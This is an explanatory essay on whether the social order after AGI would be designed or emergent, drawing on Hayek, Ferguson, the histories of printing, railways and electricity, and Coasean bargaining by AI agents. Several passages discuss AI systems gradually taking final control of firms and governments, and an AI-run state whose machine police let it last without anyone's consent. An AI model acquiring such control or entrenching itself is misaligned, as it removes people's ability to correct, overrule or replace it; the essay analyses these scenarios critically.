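# Designed or emergent social order after AGI, and whether AI could govern a society

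## What do designed and emergent social order mean, and what would it be for AI to govern?

If machines come to match or exceed people at most intellectual work, firms, states and laws will probably change. Scholars and AI developers disagree about how. Some think a government or other authority could plan the new arrangements. Others expect them to form out of millions of separate choices, much as languages and markets did. Another question is whether an AI could do the governing itself. Most of the terms used in these debates were in use before computers existed.

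An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises how people deal with one another, such as a court, a market or a firm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Both terms describe only what a system can do, not whether it has experiences or wants of its own.

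By the latest measurements, AGI has not arrived, though the evidence is uneven. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks a "50% time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves half the time. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), but models do worse on work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google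 show models handling much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. These limits matter for governing because it mostly requires judgement, and its results arrive late and are hard to check.

### Made orders and grown orders

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave the classic statement of undesigned order in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). He wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". For example, the man who first claimed a field for himself and his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. For the same reason, Ferguson distrusted stories about great lawgivers. He thought Romulus and Lycurgus got the credit for practices their peoples already followed. He went too far when he added that no people forms its constitution by agreement or copies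 its government from a plan. In 1787, delegates in Philadelphia drafted the constitution of the United States, though they borrowed a good deal from English and colonial practice.

Two centuries later, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1964) built a theory of society on the same thought in *Kinds of Order in Society*. In the sense he made standard, a spontaneous order is a social pattern that results from many people's actions but that nobody designed. Language is the usual example. The philosopher Elaine Sternberg (2025) points out in *Spontaneous Order* that nobody could have dictated meanings to a community that had no words yet. People who had a particular difficulty in making themselves understood linked a sound to a thing, and some of those pairings caught on.

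The common law, which judges in England and many of its former colonies have built up case by case, works in a similar way. A judge settles a dispute and, in giving reasons, tries to state a rule that fits the earlier decisions. Later judges do the same, with that ruling now among the earlier decisions. Nobody drafted the resulting body of law as a whole, though each judgment in it was deliberate. *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty* (2026), a guide from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, presents the common law as Hayek's prime example of how institutions evolve.

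Sternberg thinks Ferguson's phrase invites mistakes and prefers "the unintended coordination of intentional action". Her test is whether anyone did the coordinating. A committee may produce a text that none of its members wanted, but the text is still a made thing because the members had a procedure for settling the official version. A Victorian novel published in instalments, which its author altered as readers responded, is also a made thing. The novel as a genre is not, because many writers each tried to reach an audience and nobody arranged their efforts into a new literary form. By this test, a side effect of a law, or of one company's decision to release a product, does not count as spontaneous order merely because nobody foresaw it. This matters for AI because a handful of companies make decisions with very large side effects.

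In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek used two Greek words to distinguish designed from emergent order. A *taxis* is a made order, in which someone puts the parts in their places or gives them their tasks, as a general does with a line of battle. A *kosmos* is a grown order, which forms because the parts respond in regular ways to their surroundings. A taxis serves its maker's purpose and cannot become more complex than its maker can survey. The complexity of a kosmos is not limited in this way, and it has no purpose of its own, although the people inside it use it for theirs.

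A ruler who relies on a kosmos gives up control over detail. Hayek explains this with iron filings on a sheet of paper above a magnet. Someone who knows the physics can predict the general shape of the chains that the filings form, but not where a given filing will end up, because that depends on its weight and starting position and on the roughness of the paper. Similarly, a government that relies on grown order can influence the general character of the result by changing the rules, but it cannot choose who will prosper without disturbing the order.

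Which kind of order works better depends on the task. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, Hayek (1968) accepts that a designed order (taxis) is more effective where an organiser knows the available resources and pursues a single ranking of aims. He thinks an emergent order (kosmos) does better where the task depends on knowledge that is spread among thousands or millions of people and never held by one mind (the "knowledge problem").

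Every complex society combines designed and emergent order, and Hayek rejected the idea that the choice is between planning everything and planning nothing. Families, firms and governments are organisations within a wider order that nobody organised. An emergent order can even rest entirely on rules that somebody wrote on purpose. If a parliament enacts a new code of contract law, for example, nobody designs the pattern of trade that develops under it, because that pattern depends on facts the drafters could not have known.

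So the important thing is what kind of rule the authority lays down. A general rule, in Hayek's sense, applies equally to everyone in the circumstances it describes, over an unknown number of future cases, and holds whatever its effect in a particular case. The other kind applies to particular people or serves the ruler's own ends, and no sharp line separates it from a command. "No one may break a contract" is a general rule, while "This factory shall make ten thousand shoes" is a command. Laissez-faire means leaving social organisation to voluntary dealings and competition, with the state limited to general rules. Top-down design means that one authority deliberately sets the form or outcomes of social organisation.

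Grown orders are not necessarily good ones. Norman Barry's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, published by Econlib, reports that Carl Menger, who founded the Austrian school of economics to which Hayek belonged, held that a law's value lies in its usefulness, not its origin, and that common law had often harmed the common good. Hayek conceded that grown law may come to favour a ruling elite, and that deliberate legislation may then be the only practicable remedy, according to Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, a review of his book. A critic in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* finds the distinction between grown and constructed orders useful, but objects that Hayek treated it as a reason to prefer the grown ones. People who argue about AI often confuse the distinction with the preference, though the distinction can be right even if the preference is wrong.

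### Who holds power, and what the power does

Arguments about AI government also tend to merge the question of who has power with the question of what they may do with it. Hayek complained of the same confusion over the word "democracy". He wrote that the word originally meant that whatever ultimate power there is should lie with the majority or its representatives, and did not specify how far that power extends. An elected assembly is equally democratic whether it confines itself to general rules or fixes the price of bread.

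His own remedy kept elections and divided the work of government between two assemblies. The first would make only general rules. People of about forty would elect its members from among their contemporaries to serve for fifteen years. The second would run public services under those rules. A court would decide whether an act of the first assembly had the form of a general rule, and an act without that form would not be law.

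The same separation works when the power belongs to an AI.

| Who makes the final decisions | The power sets general rules | The power directs outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| People | A parliament and courts uphold property and contract law, and citizens do as they choose within it | A planning ministry sets output targets, prices and wages |
| AI | An AI system writes and enforces law of the same general kind, and citizens do as they choose within it | An AI system allots jobs, housing and investment so as to reach a chosen result |

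Objections to central planning apply to the right-hand column whoever is in charge, so they do not by themselves rule out an AI that only upholds the law (the lower left-hand cell). Objections to rule by a machine apply to the whole bottom row, even if the machine does very little. Showing that AI could plan an economy would not show that it ought to have the power to do so.

Real governments fall somewhere between the columns, since the difference between general rules and commands is one of degree. AI could make the two harder to tell apart. Human legislators write fairly short laws, partly because people have to read them. An AI could write a rule with so many conditions that it applies to exactly one person without naming them. Such a rule would in effect be a command, and a court of the kind Hayek proposed would have to look beyond the wording to recognize it as one.

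### What would count as AI government

AI can take part in government without governing. As an instrument, it carries out what human rulers have decided, such as by sorting tax returns or flagging suspect claims, and officials answer for the result. As an adviser or mediator, it proposes a policy or drafts a compromise between parties who disagree, and people remain free to ignore it. As a final authority, it makes binding decisions that no person or human body can overturn. Only this last role produces an AI-governed society, where AI systems rather than people make the final binding decisions. The term also implies some breadth, so it would apply to a country whose laws, taxes and police run without human review, but not to a city just because its traffic lights do.

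The boundaries are less clear in practice than on paper. An official who signs every recommendation, because checking takes too long and departing from the machine's advice looks reckless, still holds a formal veto. If nobody could use that veto in practice, the adviser has become the authority, regardless of the statute. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes how a similar shift might happen in a company in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay written in his own name. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than people can, even people with AI to help them. Human involvement then only slows the business down, so its owners have a strong incentive to give up control. Nobody in the story decides that machines should be in charge. AI rule could therefore arrive through a deliberate transfer of power, or it could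 emerge from separate choices made for other reasons. How it arrived would not determine which column of the table it belonged in.

"Feasible" is also ambiguous. It may mean technically possible, so that some system could gather the information, make the decisions and get them carried out. It may mean stable once begun, so that the arrangement survives rivals, attempts to seize it, and the replacement of the original system by its successors. Or it may mean acceptable to the governed, which involves legitimacy, a ruler's right to rule as distinct from its competence. AI government could be feasible in one sense but not another. A system might run the courts faultlessly over a population that never agreed to obey it, or take office with wide public support and lose its original aims after a few upgrades. Stability is not good in itself, because it includes lock-in, where an arrangement is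 so entrenched that later generations cannot change it even if they object to it.

Human rulers have found it hard to stay in power without being accepted. Hayek quotes David Hume's remark that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have only opinion to support them. Even a tyrant needs soldiers willing to serve. A government whose police and army were machines might not need that support, and it could then last without being acceptable to anyone.

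Sternberg holds that spontaneous order makes government action seldom necessary and often harmful, while advocates of planning reply that a capable enough machine would remove the old obstacles to planning. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball told a Harvard audience that people in the AI industry largely accept that AI will take growing control of companies and governing bodies. He said they find this inevitable, not that they agree it is good. Ball wants people to keep their primacy. A reply in a student publication, The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, shares that aim but warns that his remedies could leave a few companies with a monopoly. Others would deliberately hand government to a superintelligence, a view critics call "handoverism".

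## How did earlier technologies change institutions, and how much of the change was planned?

Most historians reject technological determinism, the view that a society's tools fix, or nearly fix, the form of its institutions, because societies with the same tools have organised themselves in very different ways. Karl Marx expressed the view in 1847, when he wrote that the hand-mill gives a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. If it were right, nobody would need to ask whether to plan the institutions of a world with AGI, because they would follow from what the machines could do. New technologies have still repeatedly put old institutions under strain, but how long people took to respond, and how much of the response they planned, varied a good deal from case to case.

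### The stirrup as a warning

The stirrup is the standard example of how determinist reasoning can go wrong. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup helped bring about feudalism, in which lords granted land in return for military service. A rider with stirrups can tuck a lance under his arm and put the weight of the horse behind it. White thought that Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks in the early eighth century, saw the value of this in battle. Warhorses and armour were expensive, so Martel seized church estates and granted them to followers who would fight on horseback. Over time these men became a landed warrior class.

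Critics attacked almost every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied in 1963 that he had very little evidence for when stirrups reached the Franks or how the Franks used them. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Martel's wars consisted largely of sieges, where cavalry charges are of little use. The Anglo-Saxons had stirrups too, but they still fought mainly on foot.

White allowed for some of this when he wrote that a new device only opens a door and does not compel anyone to go through it. But then the stirrup explains much less, and other factors, such as a ruler who could take church land, must explain most of the change. Someone who examined a stirrup in the year 700 could not have predicted feudal landholding from it. A list of what AGI can do may be just as little help in predicting the laws that follow.

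### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg developed his printing press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 printing had cut the price of books by two-thirds, according to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011).

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that printing changed much more than the book trade. Her book *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* lists wider dissemination, standardisation and preservation among the features of print culture. Each copy made by hand adds errors, whereas a print run gives hundreds of readers the same text or map, and they can compare notes and send in corrections for the next edition. Her shorter book, *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, traces the effects through the Renaissance, the Reformation and the rise of modern science.

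Adrian Johns, a historian at the University of Chicago, rejects nearly all of this. As Stallybrass summarises his case, printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts, and printers often sold them in small runs to narrow groups. Stallybrass adds that most scholars in the field think Johns has finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis. In a review of another historian's book, Johns described the idea of a “printing revolution” as apparently intuitive and hard to dislodge. He argues that readers came to trust print because printers and booksellers worked for generations to make it trustworthy. If he is right, the standard text depended on the work of institutions and not on the press alone.

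Economists have tried to measure the effects of the printing press without settling that argument. Dittmar compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not, allowing for factors such as universities, ports and size. The cities with presses grew no faster than the others between 1400 and 1500, but over the next century they grew 60 per cent faster than otherwise similar cities. Nearly all of the advantage went to ports. Dittmar connects this with printed arithmetics and merchants' manuals, which taught people to calculate interest and exchange rates. However, the sample is small, with only 16 ports that had presses.

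Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow quickly anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of the press. Most of the first printers had trained in Mainz and spread outwards, so a city nearby was more likely to get an early press regardless of its prospects. If nearby cities then grew faster, the press is the likely cause. Dittmar estimated by this method that a press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the sixteenth century, but the margin of error is so wide that the estimate only just differs from zero.

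Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, used the same method to study the Reformation. He estimated that having a printing press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, and that this effect fell to 29 points by 1600. He thinks politics mattered more as the century went on. In the published version, Rubin (2014), he estimates the effect at 29 points or more by 1600.

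Both estimates depend on distance from Mainz, and Zhao's *Rethinking “Distance From”* (2023) gives reasons to distrust that measure. Presses had reached more than 120 cities by 1480, so distance can hardly have kept a city from getting one by 1500. Zhao also ran simulations in which an outcome depended only on distance from one random point. Distance from a second, unrelated point still appeared to matter in 94 per cent of trials, because places near one another tend to be alike. In data on the German Reformation, cities nearer Luther's Wittenberg were more likely to become Protestant, but so were cities nearer Rome, and distance from Rome was the better predictor.

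Dittmar partly answers this objection. He repeated the test using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found a significant effect only for distance from Mainz. His simple comparison of cities also doesn't use distance. Printing probably helped cities grow and helped Protestants win them over, but the size of either effect is very uncertain.

The printing press spread with little planning. Printing fell outside the existing guild rules, and for the first fifty years governments and the Church let anyone who could raise the money set up shop. The equipment cost between four and ten years of a craftsman's wages, and some printers traveled from town to town looking for a backer. The Church was one of their biggest early customers and ordered printed indulgences, which Luther later attacked.

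The religious change involved a good deal of local planning. Rubin reports that in cities such as Strasbourg and Ulm, the council took charge and brought in preachers who favoured reform. The first territories officially became Protestant around 1525, some 75 years after Gutenberg's invention. Censorship came sooner. A papal bull of 1515 required printers to get the Church's approval before they published. The British Parliament did not pass the first copyright statute until 1710.

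### Railways and the telegraph

Railways made it cheap to move goods overland, and the telegraph made it cheap to send word ahead of them. Business firms changed more than any other institution. The Western Railroad in Massachusetts ran trains in both directions on a single track, and in October 1841 two collided head-on, killing two people and injuring seventeen. The company then split the line into divisions, each with its own managers who reported to headquarters. *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a blog summary of work by the sociologist James Beniger, adds that the railroad synchronised its watches to control train movements and regulated how staff collected data.

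Larger railroads went further. In 1855 Daniel McCallum, general superintendent of the New York and Erie, drew up what historians generally regard as the first formal organisational chart. The telegraph had added to his difficulties by bringing in more information about trouble down the line than the company knew how to handle, according to the historian Caitlin Rosenthal, cited in Slate's *The First Modern Organizational Chart Is a Thing of Beauty* (2014). McCallum gave each post clear duties and had reports sent up the hierarchy at fixed intervals, according to AcaWiki's summary of JoAnne Yates's management history, *Control Through Communication*. *Managing Big Business* traces the basic structure of the American corporation to the work of a few railroads between 1850 and 1880.

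The business historian Alfred Chandler built a general theory on these cases. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), he argued that salaried managers took over from the market wherever new technology moved goods in such volume and at such speed that someone had to coordinate them. A local merchant could use prices to decide what to ship, but a railroad needed managers to keep two trains off the same stretch of track.

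Two objections weaken the link between the technology and the institution. *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* gives the first.

The 2025 article traces the same form of organisation to the US Army. After the War of 1812, the Department of War deliberately built a hierarchy of salaried career officers, with separate staff and line departments and regular reports, to control men and supplies over thousands of miles. Between 1824 and 1838 it also lent engineers to companies building railroads, among them the Baltimore and Ohio, which other lines copied. Chandler knew of military precedents but thought the best-known one, the Springfield Armory, was relevant only to running a single factory. If the army had a many-layered organisation before the railroads did, then size and distance created the need for managers, and railroads were only one case of it.

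The other objection is that institutions adapted slowly. In *Iron Horses Versus Lightning Wires*, Schwantes found that railroad managers resisted using the telegraph to run their trains until decades after the Civil War, even on the Erie Railroad. Collisions remained common. In *Can All Be As Safe By Any Other System*, Schwantes describes managers defending American practice as cheaper and more flexible than foreign alternatives. The Western Railroad reorganised after one bad accident, but many other companies had accidents and did not reorganise.

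Attempts at common standards had a mixed record too. Schwantes reports in *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry* that most of the voluntary associations railroad officials set up to develop standards published a flurry of reports and then faded away. But standard time succeeded. In November 1883 the railroads of North America replaced about fifty local times with a handful of hourly zones, using a scheme that the secretary of their own time convention drew up. Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918. A shared clock is easier to agree on than safer signalling, because a railroad gains little by keeping a different time but has to pay for signalling even if its competitors don't.

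Government control of railway prices came late. Farmers who depended on a single line complained that it overcharged them, and in the 1870s several Midwestern states set maximum rates. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required charges across state lines to be "reasonable and just", almost sixty years after the first American passenger railways opened. A decade later the Supreme Court held that the new federal commission had no power to fix rates. Congress gave it that power only in 1906, when the companies had already been redesigning themselves for more than half a century.

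### Electricity

Electric motors made it cheap to deliver power exactly where a worker needed it. In a steam-driven factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and arranged the machines by how much power each needed rather than by the order of the work.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how factories switched from steam to electric power. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The greater gains came from putting a small motor on each machine. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of production, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

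The switch to electric motors in American factories took about forty years. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical drive in 1899 and reached half only around 1920. Owners had good reason to wait because the old buildings still worked and electricity was expensive at first. Expanding industries, which needed new plants anyway, tended to switch first. David calculated that the spread of motors could account for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

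Engineers and owners redesigned factories around electric power one plant at a time, and others copied the designs that were profitable. Nobody planned the change for the whole economy. The same process left out people who were unprofitable to serve. In 1935, when only about one American farm in ten had electricity, the federal government set up an agency to lend money to rural cooperatives. Within twenty years, nearly all farms had electricity.

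### Industrial work

Commerce was changing British institutions before factories arrived. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* describes eighteenth-century Scotland as a place where trade outgrew institutions built for a feudal world, until the Edinburgh courts were crowded with cases for which the law had no categories. On this account, no one had designed the new order. That fairly describes the trade itself, but it leaves out a good deal of deliberate planning around it. The Union with England in 1707, which commissioners negotiated article by article, opened English and colonial markets to Glasgow's merchants. Forty years later, Parliament abolished the hereditary courts of Scottish landowners.

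Mechanical spinning and steam made yarn and power cheap, but for decades most of the benefit did not reach workers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker grew by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen argues that the new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits took a larger share of income until investment caught up. Gregory Clark's wage series shows faster gains for workers, so the length and depth of the pause remain in dispute.

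Governments were slow to respond. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. An act of 1802 on the treatment of apprentices left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, and mill owners largely ignored it. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older children. It also created four paid inspectors, who finally gave Parliament a way to find out what was going on inside the mills.

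Social insurance took another fifty years. Otto von Bismarck's government in Germany introduced insurance against sickness in 1883, against accidents in 1884, and for old age and disability in 1889, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Miners, guilds and towns already ran sickness funds, and the law of 1883 extended them. In 1911 David Lloyd George borrowed the German idea for Britain and used existing friendly societies to administer much of it. Both states planned their national schemes, but they built them using funds and societies that had developed without a national plan.

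### Institutions built to a plan

Some deliberate designs have lasted. Delegates drafted the United States Constitution in less than four months, and it has been in force since 1789. Parts of it failed early. The drafters had not expected national parties, and in 1800 their method of electing a president produced a tie between two candidates of the same party, which led to an amendment. They also compromised on slavery, and the country later fought a civil war over it. Other important parts of the system were never in the plan, such as the courts' power to strike down legislation, which the text does not expressly grant and the Supreme Court claimed in 1803.

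Japan's reforms after 1868 were broader and faster. In 1871 the new Meiji government abolished about 260 feudal domains and replaced them with prefectures run by its own officials. By 1873 it had ordered compulsory schooling, conscription and a national land tax. It sent a large mission to study America and Europe, modelled its navy on Britain's, and drew heavily on Prussia for the constitution of 1889. It also built model factories, then sold most of them to private owners.

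The reforms met violent resistance, including a samurai rebellion in 1877. Under the constitution, the army and navy answered to the emperor and not to the cabinet, which helped officers escape civilian control in the 1930s. The constitution lasted until 1947, but the prefectures and the national school system outlived it.

Both groups of designers could study arrangements that already worked elsewhere, and unlike the economic planners of the twentieth century, both left most production in private hands. A designer of institutions for AGI would have nothing comparable to copy. Still, the Meiji reforms, like the American constitution, count against Ferguson's claim that no government is copied from a plan.

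### Does the pattern carry over to AGI?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi place AI in a “Long Industrial Revolution” that began two centuries ago and has included new ways of organising people as well as new machines. They count markets, bureaucracies and democracy as “social technologies”, which let strangers coordinate by simplifying a complicated world. A price leaves out nearly everything about how someone made a product, and official statistics leave out most of a person's life. Farrell and Shalizi see large language models as another way of summarising what people have written and done. They expect AI to relieve some problems of organisation, worsen others and create new ones, as earlier social technologies did.

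The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't consider AI unimportant. They reject technological determinism and expect large economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, making products with it, and people adopting those products. Adoption may require firms, habits and laws to change, so methods can advance within months without adoption speeding up.

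They support this with evidence of slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was relying on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. They also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Because the survey is now more than two years old, it is better evidence that widespread use can be light at first than that it stays light.

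The main objection to comparing AGI with earlier technologies is that none of them could make decisions across the whole range of intellectual work or replace the people who staff institutions. Part of the forty-year delay David described came from people learning how to redesign factories around electric motors, and AGI could do much of the equivalent learning itself. Another part came from waiting for old buildings to wear out, and AGI would not remove that wait. Ministries, courts and insurance offices have less heavy equipment to replace than factories do, so the electrical delay may be a poor guide to them. But they have legal duties, and voters and judges may refuse a change. Greater intelligence does not automatically shorten the delays these cause.

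AGI could also weaken the people who press for reform. In the nineteenth century, protection came decades after the harm, and it depended on workers keeping some power in the meantime. Mill owners needed their labor, and Bismarck worried about how they would vote. In Allen's account, wages caught up once there was enough capital for workers to share in the gains. If machines could do nearly all the work, and staff the offices as well, people seeking new protections like the Factory Acts would have less to bargain with.

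Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they point out that people have long talked about markets and bureaucracies as if these had minds. A bureaucracy can produce decisions that none of its members wanted. Its members can still refuse an order, as can the soldiers a tyrant depends on, but an office staffed by software might not have that check.

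Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They predict a world where people and organisations keep control of AI that is far more capable than today's, but they do not claim to know what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

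## Why might new forms of organisation arise from AGI without a designer?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, when a factory owner could in principle buy every part and every hour of work from whoever offered the best price. His answer was that using a market costs money, because someone has to find a partner, strike a bargain and make sure the other side keeps it. Economists now call these expenses transaction costs. A firm avoids some of them by hiring people on open-ended contracts and telling them what to do. But management costs money too, and more so as a firm grows and its managers lose track of what is going on. A firm therefore expands until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

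Suppose a company needs its contracts translated. An employee costs $500 a job. An outside translator charges $400, but finding her, agreeing terms and checking her work costs another $200, so the company keeps the job in-house. If software cut the $200 to $20, the company would buy the translation for $420. Managers elsewhere would make similar comparisons for other tasks, and the boundaries of firms would move without anyone having to plan it.

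In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal, to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. Learning prices, negotiating terms and monitoring compliance are mostly office work, which a capable enough agent could do for very little money. It could also be more patient than a person. Standard models of bargaining assume that people want to finish because their time is valuable, but an agent can run many negotiations at once and start haggling over a summer rental eighteen months ahead. Shahidi and colleagues think people will first use agents where they already pay intermediaries, as in house sales and job searches, and that agents will later negotiate deals that nobody now thinks worth the effort.

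AI could make firms larger by helping a chief executive supervise far more work than she can today. Coase thought the telephone and the telegraph tended to make firms larger because they made distant operations cheaper to manage, and the American railroads fit that view. The effect of AI on firm size depends on whether it cuts the cost of managing by more than it cuts the cost of dealing with outsiders, which will probably differ between industries.

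Some of the new arrangements might not look like firms. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that answers a user's request by calling on a second agent, which calls on a third, and so on. If payment flows back along the chain according to how useful each contribution was, every agent has a reason to specialise. A chain like this could do a firm's work for one task and then dissolve.

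Agents could also make old designs practical. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method for matching applicants to places. Each applicant applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice, until every applicant has a place or has run out of choices. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The method needs long rankings, which few people could produce for a thousand jobs, but Shahidi and colleagues expect an agent to be able to draft one from a description of what its user wants. The rankings would then determine who works where without anyone deciding it, although someone would still have to write the matching rule.

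### Bargaining in place of regulation

In 1960 Coase applied similar reasoning to pollution and other harms that people impose on their neighbours. Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 of harm to each of 1,000 neighbours, and a $20,000 filter would stop it. The total harm is $50,000, so fitting the filter would leave people $30,000 better off overall. Suppose also that the law allows the smoke, so the neighbours have to pay for the filter.

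If it costs $40 to include each neighbour in the deal, negotiation costs $40,000 and the total is $60,000. This exceeds the $50,000 of harm, so the smoke continues. If agents cut the negotiating cost to $1 each, the total falls to $21,000, and each neighbour can pay $21 to avoid $50 of harm. The deal would be worthwhile at any negotiating cost below $30 per neighbour.

If the law instead gives the neighbours a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter, because paying 1,000 people to put up with the smoke would cost more. The law therefore determines whether there is smoke only when bargaining is expensive. Otherwise, the factory installs the filter under either law, and the law only determines who pays for it.

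This is a large part of the case for regulation. A government can require the result that people would have agreed on if they could have afforded to negotiate, but to do so it has to know the costs. If the filter cost $80,000, a strict clean-air rule would make the factory spend $30,000 more than the smoke's total harm. Buying the neighbours' permission to pollute would cost $90,000 if each negotiation cost $40, which is more than the filter, but only $51,000 if each cost $1. Cheap bargaining would therefore let people negotiate an exception to a rule that did not suit their case.

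In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, turns this reasoning into a political programme. He imagines that everyone has a personal agent that uses detailed information about their preferences to bargain for them all day. If a family had a child with asthma, their agent would post a high price for diesel trucks entering the street. A delivery company's agent would either pay the residents this "clean air fee" or reroute the truck. If a neighbour in labour needed the quickest route to hospital, the residents' agents would drop the price to let her through.

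Rules on noise, parking and traffic could then change whenever people's circumstances did, without a council vote. Krier agrees with Hayek that planners cannot know enough about individual lives to set such rules well. But he would keep the state to define property, run the courts and forbid acts that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. He would also keep equal votes, regardless of wealth, for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. His own example conflicts with this, since in it a developer buys the consent of every homeowner on the street.

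### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

Any one homeowner can refuse the developer, and the factory with the $80,000 filter has the same problem. It would save $29,000 by buying permission from all 1,000 neighbours, so the last one to sign could demand most of that saving. If several neighbours try this, the deal collapses, no matter how little it costs to negotiate.

Krier suggests that homeowners pool their agents. Each would privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and the software would combine these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He thinks homeowners would then do best to answer honestly, because asking too much might sink the sale and everyone gets the same price anyway. But a member whose figure affects the group's price can still gain by raising it a little. If members' figures don't affect the price, some will find it too low, and they must either lose their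 veto or block the sale.

His other remedy is a tax on the price each owner claims, so an owner who claims a house is worth $10 million to stop a development has to pay tax on $10 million. A coalition that blocked a project would also have to compensate the people who lost out as a result. These measures might well work, but an authority would have to impose them on people who never agreed to them, which would bring back some of the coercion that bargaining was meant to replace.

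Free riding is the opposite difficulty. When the neighbours have to pay for the filter, anyone who stays out of the deal still breathes the clean air. Krier writes that agents for 10,000 residents could form a coalition in a nanosecond, which he says would solve the collective action problem. Speed helps people find one another, but a loyal agent might still calculate that its user does best when the others pay. The neighbours could agree that nobody pays unless enough people pledge. That would protect them from wasting their money, but each would still hope the others pledged enough without them. Towns usually avoid this problem by taxing everyone.

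The results of bargaining also depend on what people already have. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even if the pollution does him great harm. People tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional and would leave it to existing law and democratic politics, with public vouchers to give poorer people a decent agent. His scheme assumes that people will still have money to bargain with, which competition from AI might take away.

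Tomašev and colleagues would go further and give each user the same budget of a special currency. Users' agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, in an auction based on one that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin devised. Afterwards, nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. The researchers acknowledge that better agents might bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that the auction would leave out the wishes of people without an agent.

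Private information causes losses even if negotiation is free and the starting rights are fair. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for one buyer and one seller who each know what an item is worth to them but not to the other, when the ranges of possible values overlap. No procedure can ensure a trade whenever the buyer values the item more, as long as both sides take part voluntarily and look after their own interests, and no outsider puts in money. The buyer gains by understating the item's value and the seller by overstating it, and sometimes they do this so much that a deal that would benefit both fails.

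In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values for an item are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each submits a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the linear equilibrium, each side's price is a straight-line function of its value, and neither can gain by changing its rule alone. A buyer with value *v* bids ⅔*v* + 1/12, and a seller with value *c* asks ⅔*c* + 1/4. A buyer who values the item at 0.6 bids about 0.48 and a seller who values it at 0.4 asks about 0.52, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of 0.2.

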